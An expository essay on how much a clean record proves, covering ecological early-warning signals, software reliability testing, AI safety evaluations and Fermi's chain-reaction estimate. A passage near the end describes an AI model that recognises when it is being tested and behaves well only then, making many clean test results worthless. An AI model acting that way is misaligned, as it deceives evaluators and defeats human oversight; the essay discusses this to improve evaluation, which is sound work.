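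The average amount of algae may barely change before a collapse, so ecologists look at how quickly the lake recovers from small disturbances, such as a storm or a warm week. The amount of algae soon returns to its usual level when the lake is far from the tipping point. As the lake gets closer, the forces that pull it back weaken, so recovery takes longer. This is called critical slowing down. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea to physicists who studied magnets close to the temperature at which they lose their magnetism.

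Slow recovery leaves two marks on a series of measurements. Let x be the difference between the amount of algae and its usual level, and let r be the fraction of that difference that remains at the next measurement. Then:

next x = r × current x + new random disturbance

As r rises, each measurement resembles the one before it more closely, and r is in fact the correlation between neighbouring measurements (the lag-one autocorrelation). The measurements also vary more, because old disturbances are still fading when new ones arrive. If V is the variance of x and σ² is the variance of the new disturbances, V settles at the level where V = r²V + σ², which gives

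V = σ² / (1 − r²)

When r is 0.5, a disturbance halves by the next measurement, and the variance is 1.33σ². When r is 0.9, a disturbance takes between six and seven measurements to halve, and the variance is 5.26σ². The lake's variance is now about four times as large, although the weather is no rougher than before.

Ecologists usually look for a warning by calculating the autocorrelation and variance over a window of recent measurements, moving the window forward through the record, and checking whether either number trends upwards. A null observation is a record in which neither number trends upwards.

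### A warning in a whole lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) changed a lake's food web to see whether the warning signs would appear. Small fish that eat zooplankton dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass, a predator. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,300 young ones. The small fish declined, larger zooplankton took over, and the amount of algae swung up and down. By mid-August 2010, the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass already dominated. The team had left that lake alone and measured it in the same way to separate the effect of the bass from that of the weather.

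The researchers sampled both lakes daily for three summers, and floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. For much of 2009, chlorophyll varied far more in the lake with the added bass than in its neighbour. That July, chlorophyll in the lake with the added bass also almost stopped recovering from small disturbances. These signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

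That lead time is measured to the end of the change, and the food web had already begun to reorganise when the signs appeared. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they had created ideal conditions for detecting a warning, since they pushed the lake slowly, sampled it often and had a second lake for comparison. Seeing no signs under those conditions would have been good evidence that no such change was under way. But we can't infer from one success how often warnings appear in lakes that nobody has set up for the purpose.

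### Lakes that had already changed

Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, examined 16 series of measurements from five well-studied lakes in Europe and the United States. Each series tracked something like water clarity or the abundance of one species, and each ended in a sudden and lasting change. They looked for four warning signs. Autocorrelation rose in 10 of the series, variability rose in 9, fluctuations shifted from fast to slow in 10, and skewness, or lopsidedness, changed as expected in 7.

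At least one of the four signs came before the change in 14 of the 16 series, sometimes by several years. Four coin tosses per series would produce at least one head about as often, in 15 of the 16 on average. Theorists have proposed that, at a minimum, autocorrelation and variability should rise together. That happened in only 5 series, while two coin tosses per series would produce two heads in 4 of them on average. Only 3 of the 64 trends stood out from simulated stable records in more than half of the team's comparisons.

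The signs aren't really independent, so the coin comparison is rough. A bigger problem is that Gsell and colleagues had no comparable stable lakes, so they couldn't measure how often the signs appear in such lakes. Without that rate, we can't calculate how much the absence of signs should count against a coming collapse.

Studying only collapses can also make warning signs seem more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so the population never drifted towards a tipping point, but random births and deaths still wiped it out in 266 runs. In many of those runs, variance or autocorrelation rose beforehand, and rose more strongly than in runs where the population survived.

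A population falls below the threshold by chance only if it suffers losses in quick succession, because otherwise it would recover. During such a run, successive counts are similar to each other and far from the average, which raises both measures. A researcher who examined only the 266 collapses might therefore conclude that the method had detected a population in slow decline. But someone watching a population in real time would see many similar dips that ended in recovery. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) also shows that any large chance deviation raises the variance, whether or not a collapse follows.

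The fallacy in the title is named after prosecutors who treat the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that the defendant is innocent. The ecological version treats the chance of a warning given a collapse as the chance of a collapse given a warning. It also makes the absence of a warning look too reassuring, because counting warnings that preceded a collapse by chance raises the apparent detection rate. The remedy is to include systems that didn't collapse, as Howe did with training runs in which copying was impossible.

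### A count that includes the quiet records

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, did include them. They analysed 126 records, averaging 39 years in length, of the abundance of 55 types of organism, from algae to seabirds, in British lakes and the North Sea. They looked for turning points, where the long-term trend changed, for example from steady to falling, and counted a rise in variance or autocorrelation as a successful warning if a turning point followed within ten years.

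| | Rising variance | Rising autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Turning points with a warning | 16 | 19 |
| Turning points without one | 64 | 61 |
| Warnings with no turning point | 90 | 72 |

Variance gave no warning before 80% of the turning points, and autocorrelation gave none before 76%. The paper reports these misses as 38% and 40% because it counts them as shares of all the cases in each column, including the false alarms. When a warning did appear, a turning point followed only 15% of the time for variance and 21% for autocorrelation.

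The likelihood ratio for "no warning seen" also depends on how often no warning appears when no turning point is coming. The table doesn't give that figure, but we can estimate it from others in the paper by treating each record as a whole. Variance never rose significantly in 14 of the 35 records with at least one turning point (40%) and 38 of the 91 records with none (42%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.96, so seeing no rise in variance barely changes the odds of a turning point.

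Autocorrelation showed no warning sign in 22 of the 35 records with turning points (63%) and 48 of the 91 without (53%), a ratio of about 1.2. The sign was missing slightly more often in records with turning points, which may be due to chance or to how researchers collected the data. Ten of the 11 records of top predators had turning points, and researchers often count such animals only once a year, which leaves few measurements in which a sign could appear.

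These ratios are rough because they ignore when in the record a sign appeared. Many of the turning points were also much milder than a lake becoming murky. Burthe and colleagues suggest that the signs might work better before catastrophic changes, though they note that in theory the signs should come before milder changes too.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared honeybee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived, using records from ten colonies in northern Italy. All five colonies that beekeepers had treated against a parasitic mite survived, while four of the five untreated colonies died. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November.

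The team scored each sign by roughly the chance that a colony that later collapsed showed a stronger warning than one that survived, so guessing would score 0.5. Rising variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on the full data, and rising autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did better, at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten colonies allow at most 25 such comparisons, so the scores are imprecise, but they give no reason to treat a hive as safe because it lacks the signs that theory predicts.

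### Why the signs don't appear

Some collapses happen without a slow loss of stability. A cyclone can wreck a healthy coral reef, and a sudden increase in fishing can push a healthy fish population below the level from which it can recover. A run of bad luck can also cause a collapse without any outside shock, as in the 266 simulated collapses. Because nothing weakens these systems beforehand, they recover from small disturbances as quickly as ever until they collapse. Marten Scheffer, an ecologist whose work helped to establish the field, told Wageningen University's magazine, Resource (2017), that nobody can ever predict a shift because chance always plays a part. His group now calls the signs "indicators of resilience" instead of early warnings.

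Warning signs are also harder to detect in systems that respond slowly to change. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) simulated systems heading for a tipping point and took 2,500 measurements of each before it tipped. They set their test for warning signs to give a false alarm for a stable system 2.5% of the time. The test detected about 95% of the approaching collapses in systems that responded quickly, but only about 40% in systems that responded a fifth as fast. A slow system, such as the deep ocean or an ice sheet, may tip before measurements show that its recovery is getting slower.

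Warning signs are also harder to detect when pressure builds quickly. When van der Bolt and colleagues increased the pressure on a fast system eight times as quickly, detection fell from 100% to between 60% and 68%, partly because the system collapsed before they could take as many measurements.

Pressure can also build too slowly for a short record to show clear warning signs. In *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) found that slow pressure gave the clearest signs when every simulated record ran from the start of the pressure to the collapse, because it left the longest records. When they kept only the last 240 measurements of each, slow pressure generally gave weaker signs, because the system's stability had changed little over that stretch. A conservation manager with 20 years of data usually has only part of the record too, so a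 flat trend might mean that the population is stable or that it is losing stability too slowly for the data to show.

Ecologists may also measure the wrong thing. Bees keep a hive at around 35 °C in summer, and some of the colonies that Proverbio and colleagues studied held that temperature from August to October while their numbers fell. The temperature stayed steady because the remaining bees were still regulating it. Gsell and colleagues similarly concluded that ecologists need to know what drives a change before they can choose what to monitor. That is hardest to know when nobody has seen that kind of collapse before.

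Even with the right measurement, the record is often too short to show warning signs. Neighbouring measurements contain overlapping information, and the overlap grows as recovery slows, so the data become less informative as the tipping point approaches. A hundred measurements determine the variance about as precisely as 60 independent ones if the correlation between neighbours is 0.5, but only about as precisely as 10 if it is 0.9. In a simulation of a bee colony, Proverbio and colleagues found no lasting significant signs with a year of data at each of ten rising death rates. They needed about 1,600 days at each rate, far longer than a mite infestation usually takes to kill a colony.

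Systems can also approach tipping points without slowing down. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) review several examples in *Early warning signals*. In one model of a food chain spread over six patches of habitat, a small increase in environmental variability wipes out the top predator without any earlier change in the variance or skewness of any species' numbers. In another, the variance of a prey population *falls* as predation approaches the level that will destroy it. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe further cases of "critical speeding up", in which variance and autocorrelation both fall before the change, so someone watching for them to rise would be wrongly reassured.

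### The value of silence

Boettiger and Hastings also argued that nobody should use a warning sign without stating how often it misses a collapse and how often it gives a false alarm. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), they showed how to estimate both rates from a single record. They fitted two models to the record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting towards a tipping point. They simulated 500 records from each model and counted how often a test correctly distinguished records from the two models.

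They compared two tests, one based on rising variance and one based on which of the two models fits better. The table shows the share of approaching collapses that each test detected with a 5% false alarm rate. Seeing no warning divides the odds of a collapse by the factor in the last column, which is 0.95 divided by the miss rate.

| Record | Test | Detected | No warning divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
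| Simulated population, 40 measurements | Rising variance | 25% | 1.3 |
| Simulated population, 40 measurements | Model comparison | 61% | 2.4 |
| Water fleas in a laboratory, 16 measurements | Rising variance | 5.0% | 1.0 |
| Water fleas in a laboratory, 16 measurements | Model comparison | 34% | 1.4 |
| Antarctic ice core, 121 measurements | Rising variance | 5.4% | 1.0 |
| Antarctic ice core, 121 measurements | Model comparison | 100% | over 150 |

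Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a population like the simulated one is heading for collapse. If the variance test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 16%. If the model comparison finds nothing, it falls to about 9%. With the ice core, which records the period before the abrupt end of an ice age, the same 121 measurements can provide almost no reassurance or a great deal, depending on how one analyses them. (The figure of 150 comes from the rule of three, since the comparison made no errors in 500 simulated records.)

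*No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* reports that 25 years of data on two rare birds contained no consistent rise in variance, autocorrelation or skewness. If surveyors counted the birds once a year, the record has about 25 measurements, not many more than the 16 for the water fleas, where the absence of rising variance was uninformative. The numbers of both birds had also stayed fairly steady, which is good evidence that they hadn't collapsed yet, but the lack of slowing down adds little evidence about what will happen next.

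Using several signs might help, but only if someone decides in advance how to combine them. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* found that before a major shift in the central Baltic Sea, some methods gave a clear warning and others gave a weak one or none. Someone who didn't know the outcome would have had to decide which methods to trust. Raising the alarm on any one sign would miss fewer collapses but cause more false alarms, while requiring all the signs to agree would mean that many collapses come without a warning.

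Every figure in the table also depends on the assumption that any collapse will follow a gradual approach to one particular kind of tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings call this a "best-case scenario". The model comparison does well because it tests for a specific pattern, so it can't be expected to detect a collapse that happens in another way.

In van der Bolt and colleagues' results, the test misses about 5% of collapses in a fast-responding system that is gradually losing stability, so the absence of a warning divides the odds of such a collapse by nearly 20. In a slow-responding one, the test misses about 60%, so the absence of a warning divides the odds by only 1.6. Before a collapse caused by a sudden shock, a warning is as likely to be absent as in a stable system, so its absence doesn't change the odds of that kind of collapse.

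A manager who doesn't know which kind of collapse to expect has to average over both. Suppose the system responds quickly, and the only uncertainty is whether a collapse would come from gradual loss of stability or from a shock. If shocks cause 10% of such collapses, the absence of warning signs divides the odds of collapse by about 7. The divisor falls to 1.9 if shocks cause half of them, and to 1.1 if shocks cause 90%.

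Ecologists seldom know these proportions. Boettiger and Hastings note that even after a sudden change, ecologists often can't tell from the historical record whether conditions had been getting worse or the change happened by chance. The manager of a system that has never collapsed has even less evidence, and has to estimate the proportions from how the system works and what happened to similar systems.

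## Software that has not yet failed

Ecologists usually have only one record of a lake and can't rerun its history. Software engineers can run the same program millions of times under conditions they choose, so they should be able to learn much more from tests that find no failures. Engineers have argued for decades about how much such tests prove, because a single failure of some software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, could kill hundreds of people.

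### A billion quiet hours

The best-known target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. It excludes software faults, but *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that software should have to meet numerical targets too. The target is less extreme than it sounds. If one system on each of 1,000 aircraft just met it, the chance of at least one such failure in 30 years would still be about 10%, and each aircraft has many such systems.

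Software doesn't wear out. It fails when an input triggers a design fault, and failures look random because nobody knows when such an input will arrive. Littlewood and Strigini assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior opinion about what it is. After t hours without a failure, the chance of at least s more is then

P(s more clean hours) = t / (t + s)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99% chance of lasting another 10 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have even a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. By the rule of three, it would need to run for three billion hours without failing to give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a billion hours.

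Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for one copy to fail, and 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. The wait is much shorter for a system that handles few inputs. If it received one input a day in use, and each input took a tenth of a second to test, testers would wait about 16 months.

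A heavily used system can fail every day even if testing found no failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. If an AI model fails once in 10 million requests and answers 100 million a day, it will fail about ten times a day. A test of 10,000 requests would find no failures 99.9% of the time.

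Engineers can also fix each fault they find, but later fixes help less because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average wait. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

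### Common harms and rare ones

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

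By March 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had recorded about 220 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, the distance would still fall short of the 275 million miles needed. Human drivers with the national average death rate would have had a 9% chance of driving that far without a death.

The same miles are much better evidence about more common harms. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo puts the difference at 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but the result applies only to the mapped city roads where the cars drive.

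Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a similar contrast in safety tests of AI models. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and we want to know whether its true rate of harmful answers is at some worrying level or half that. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, the clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the result divides those odds by only 1.3, and if it is 1 in 100,000, the result barely changes them.

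A test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of attackers can get harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to get a harmful answer from a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of 9. A tester using ordinary prompts to distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to get equally strong evidence.

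### Putting the doubt where it hurts

Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants to claim that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. A test that short can support the claim only if the assessor practically believed it beforehand. The assessor's prior beliefs therefore matter more than the test, but hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate.

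In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, such as a 50% chance that the program has no fault. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the assessor reports the most pessimistic conclusion that any of them gives after testing.

Before applying the method, consider a program that is equally likely to be faultless or to fail once in every 1,000 runs on average. It then completes 3,000 runs without failing. A faultless program would always do this, while a faulty one would do it with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So

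P(faultless) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

If a faulty program would instead fail once in 10,000 runs, it would have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The same 3,000 failure-free runs would then raise the probability that a program is faultless from 50% to only 57%.

An assessor who states only that there is a 50% chance of no fault hasn't chosen between these failure rates, or any others. Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the worst prior for predicting the next run puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, q. If θ is the initial probability of no fault and n is the number of clean runs, then

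P(next run fails) = (1 − θ) × q(1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ)

The worst failure rate is neither very high nor very low. A program with a high rate would almost certainly have failed during the tests, while one with a very low rate would probably pass them but is also unlikely to fail on the next run. The term q(1 − q)ⁿ is largest when 1 − q = nq, which gives q = 1/(n + 1). The denominator moves the worst rate up slightly, to about 1 in 2,350 in this example.

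The table shows what 3,000 clean runs prove for different failure rates, starting from even odds of no fault.

| Failure rate if faulty | Chance of 3,000 clean runs if faulty | Probability of no fault | Chance that the next run fails | Chance of a failure in the next million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost nil | almost 100% | almost nil | almost nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 95% | 1 in 21,000 | 5% |
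| 1 in 2,350 | 28% | 78% | 1 in 10,800 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 57% | 1 in 23,500 | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 51% | 1 in 203,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 50% | 1 in 2 million | 32% |

The assessor can conclude, without guessing the failure rate, that the next run has at most a 1-in-10,800 chance of failing. But the worst case for the next million runs is a different failure rate, because even a rare fault has time to show up in that many runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Someone who used the worst prior for the next run to predict the next million would estimate a 22% risk of failure, when it could be as high as 49%.

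For a test of a dangerous capability, "faultless" corresponds to a model that can't do the task at all, and the failure rate corresponds to how often an attempt succeeds. The last column matters most if an attacker can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly distinguishes single attempts from a campaign of many attempts. A clean test record is evidence about single attempts, but the campaign determines the risk after release.

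### Where the starting confidence comes from

Raising θ, the assessor's initial confidence, from 50% to 90% lowers the worst-case chance of failure on the next run from 1 in 10,800 to about 1 in 76,000. Getting the same improvement by testing would take about seven times as many clean runs. If θ is zero and the assessor states nothing else, the method gives no useful limit, because the worst-case prior can put all its probability on a high failure rate, which no clean record can change.

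*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) tests the method on a simulated underwater robot. It assumes a 90% chance that the robot could never fail catastrophically from a certain unsafe state. After 49 simulated missions without such a failure, the method gave an upper limit of 3.2 in 100,000 for the probability of one. The true value in the simulation was 1 in 100,000, so the limit was cautious but still useful.

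In practice, 90% confidence is hard to justify. An assessor might base it on the developers' track record. If all n products built with a method have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. Ten successes would give 92%. But confirming that each product met a one-in-a-billion target would take the same impossible amount of testing. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed experiments to check a theory that predicts reliability from the confidence that software standards provide.

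### Failures nobody has listed

So far, the calculations treat failure as a single kind of event, but an AI system can fail in many ways. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, extend the rule of three to this case. If there are M possible kinds of failure, a simple 95% upper limit on the rate of every kind not yet seen is

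ln(M / 0.05) / n

After 3,000 runs, the limit is about 1 in 1,000 for one kind of failure, but 1 in 300 if there are 1,000 kinds. If the number of kinds is unlimited, testers can't get a useful limit from the number of runs alone and also have to use the pattern of what they have seen.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses that pattern to decide when a developer can stop testing. If recent sessions keep revealing new kinds of failure, many more probably remain, but if they only repeat known kinds, the next session is less likely to reveal a new one. The paper's method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind, and the limit stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit used this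 way would be too optimistic.

Their limit applies to how often new kinds of failure occur, not how bad they are. A developer could be confident that fewer than 1% of sessions will produce a new kind of failure and still not know whether one of those failures would be catastrophic.

### When the system changes

A clean record is useful only if future runs resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another, and that nobody knows how to convert a test result from one environment to another. Testers may try a few thousand prompts on an AI model before release, but users will make different requests, have longer conversations and use new tools.

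The test runs must also differ enough from each other. If 3,000 runs consist of 30 prompts repeated 100 times, and a fault always affects the same 1 in 1,000 prompts, the tester has checked only 30 cases. Completing all the runs without a failure then raises the probability of no fault from 50% to only 51%, instead of 95%. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence between runs can significantly change the conclusions of conservative Bayesian inference.

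Changing the software creates a bigger problem, because a fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Engineers can rule this out only by running the changed program for a long time. Zhao and colleagues also note that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. A system in service will therefore usually have a clean record since its last redesign, so the important fact is the length of that record.

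Suppose an updated program has a 50% chance of behaving exactly like the old one, and otherwise has a 50% chance of containing a fault, as the old one did before testing. After 3,000 clean runs, the old program is 95% likely to be faultless. The new one is then about 73% likely to be faultless, halfway between 95% and 50%. If the old record doesn't apply at all, the probability is 50%.

Engineers who design bridges or engines can often carry confidence over to a new design by making small changes and adding safety margins. This works less well for software, where a tiny change in the code or the input can have a large effect. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. The problem is worse for a new AI model, which may have different training data and far more computing power behind it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy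 network were a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra.

### A record that is too clean

A clean record may also mean that the detector doesn't work. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a police line-up. Drawing on earlier experiments, it assumes that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. It also assumes that 1% of line-ups are so biased that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

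If the odds of guilt start even, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, but ten raise it to only about 59%. Ten witnesses with such unreliable memories would hardly ever agree in a fair line-up, so their agreement suggests that the line-up was biased. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty.

Software tests differ because a faultless program should pass every time. If a working failure detector never gives false alarms, a perfect record isn't suspicious, but the chance that the detector is broken still limits how strongly the record can show that the program is faultless. If a working detector does give occasional false alarms, a long enough run without any alarms is evidence that the detector is broken.

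The table uses the earlier program, which has even odds of being faultless or failing once in 1,000 runs. It shows the probability that the program is faultless after a series of runs with no alarm of any kind. The last two columns assume a 1% chance that the detector is broken and will never give an alarm.

| Silent runs | Detector certain to work | 1% chance broken, no false alarms | 1% chance broken, false alarms once in 1,000 runs if working |
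|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 94% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 98% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99% | 50% |

In the last column, a working detector would give about ten false alarms in 10,000 runs. If there are none, the detector is almost certainly broken, and the probability of no fault returns to its value before testing. Testers can catch a broken detector by occasionally feeding it a known failure and checking that it raises an alarm.

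An AI model that recognises tests creates a similar problem. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, combining many test results may add little, because they all depend on that strategy. A thousand clean results could then reflect one decision to behave well during tests, and planting known failures in the test logs wouldn't reveal this.

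### An empty tail

In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) describes how missing data could have led to a false conclusion. Mao had three small language models repeatedly use a software tool that failed at set rates, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000, and measured how much they wrote about the failures. Mao expected the explanations to get longer as failures became rarer, then become much shorter once failures were rare enough to look like noise.

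The tool didn't fail in any of the 90 groups of 50 trials at the three lowest failure rates. An early analysis seemed to show that collapse at those rates, but there were no failures for the models to explain. Any one group was likely to have no failures, with a chance of 95% at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 99.5% at 1 in 10,000.

Mao calls this an "empty-tail artifact" and recommends counting the events at each rate before interpreting the curve. When Mao reran the 90 groups with one guaranteed failure in each, the collapse disappeared. When models had to explain a failure immediately, they wrote an average of 17 to 19 words at the lowest rates, compared with a peak of 28 at a rate of 1 in 20. Individual answers varied so much in length that even the peak may be due to chance.

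The 90 empty groups were also probably weaker evidence than 90 independent groups would have been. Mao used the same random seed for all 30 groups at each rate, so they probably shared one schedule of failures. If so, the 90 groups amounted to only three independent draws, and there was a 92% chance that all three would be empty.

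## Nuclear fission and other past jumps in technology

Each invention arrives only once, so people who want to know whether AI capabilities could arrive abruptly look at how earlier technologies arrived. Nuclear fission is a common example, because in less than four years physicists went from doubting that a chain reaction was possible to running one.

### What Fermi said

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that there will be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no signal that makes everyone agree it is close. One of his examples was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but ran the first such reaction three years later. If even Fermi did not foresee this, Yudkowsky argued, AI researchers may feel that human-level AI is decades away until it has nearly arrived.

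The story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, which he recorded about two decades later. In January 1939, Szilard learned that a uranium nucleus can split when it absorbs a neutron. If the split released more neutrons, those could split more nuclei, and the result might be a bomb. Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to urge Fermi to keep such ideas secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When they asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility", which he put at 10%, that fission released neutrons and made a chain reaction possible. Rabi objected that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

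If Szilard remembered correctly, Yudkowsky's figure of 10% for Fermi's estimate is right, but Fermi gave it by early February 1939, before anyone had done the key experiment. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for neutrons from splitting uranium and within an afternoon found about two for every neutron absorbed. Fermi, who had thought of a chain reaction independently, soon found them too. His 10% was therefore a prior, and he hadn't based it on a search that found nothing. One success doesn't show that it was a bad estimate. The outcome favours someone who said 50% over Fermi by a factor of only 5.

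*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that Fermi lost the argument about secrecy. But by Szilard's account, Fermi won it that spring. After a French team published its neutron results, Fermi insisted on publishing too, and the department head agreed.

The supplement makes a better point about people who defend Fermi by noting that the Earth had never exploded in a natural chain reaction. That fact is the closest thing to a null observation in this case, but it is almost no evidence about whether engineers could start a reaction by purifying the materials and arranging them deliberately. Uranium ore would not have exploded on its own either way.

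The lack of news over the following year was uninformative for a simpler reason. Szilard recalled that between June 1939 and April 1940, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on whether a chain reaction was possible, so there would have been no American results to report.

### A number that had to reach one

Whether a chain reaction can sustain itself depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 1.05, 100 neutrons lead to 105, then about 110, and the reaction grows, but if k is 0.99, they lead to 99 and the reaction dies out. Fermi later recalled that a slightly higher or lower figure could have decided whether a chain reaction was possible.

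Even when k is below one, each neutron starts a short chain. It leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. Counting the original neutron, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. At k = 1, it has no limit. The neutron count therefore rises slowly and then shoots up, but its inverse is proportional to 1 − k, which falls steadily to zero. Physicists can plot the inverse as they add material and extend the line to predict how much material will sustain the reaction.

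k depends on the purity and arrangement of the materials, and on size, because fewer neutrons escape from a larger structure. Physicists first estimated k for an imaginary structure of infinite size. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account from 1945, gives a figure of about 0.87 for autumn 1941, when nobody could be certain that k could ever exceed one. It gives about 0.98 for May 1942, achieved with purer uranium oxide, and 1.007 for an experiment that July. After that, the physicists had good reason to think that a big enough structure would work. According to an account published by the Nuclear Museum, they built and tested thirty that were too small.

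In late 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago built the full-sized pile of graphite and uranium one layer at a time. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre and measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) used a refined version of the inverse plot. If k for an infinite pile were exactly one, the foil's activity, A, would grow with the square of the pile's effective radius, R, so R²/A would stay constant. If this k were greater than one, R²/A would fall to zero at the critical size.

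The table shows some of Fermi's measurements. The last column extends a straight line through each row and the one above it.

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

The pile reached its critical size at about layer 56. When less than half of it was built, extending a straight line with a ruler would have predicted that size to within nine layers, and every error in the table is on the safe side. Extrapolating from the activity itself would have been much less accurate. A straight line through the counts at layers 45 and 51 predicts about 5,900 at layer 54, less than half the true figure.

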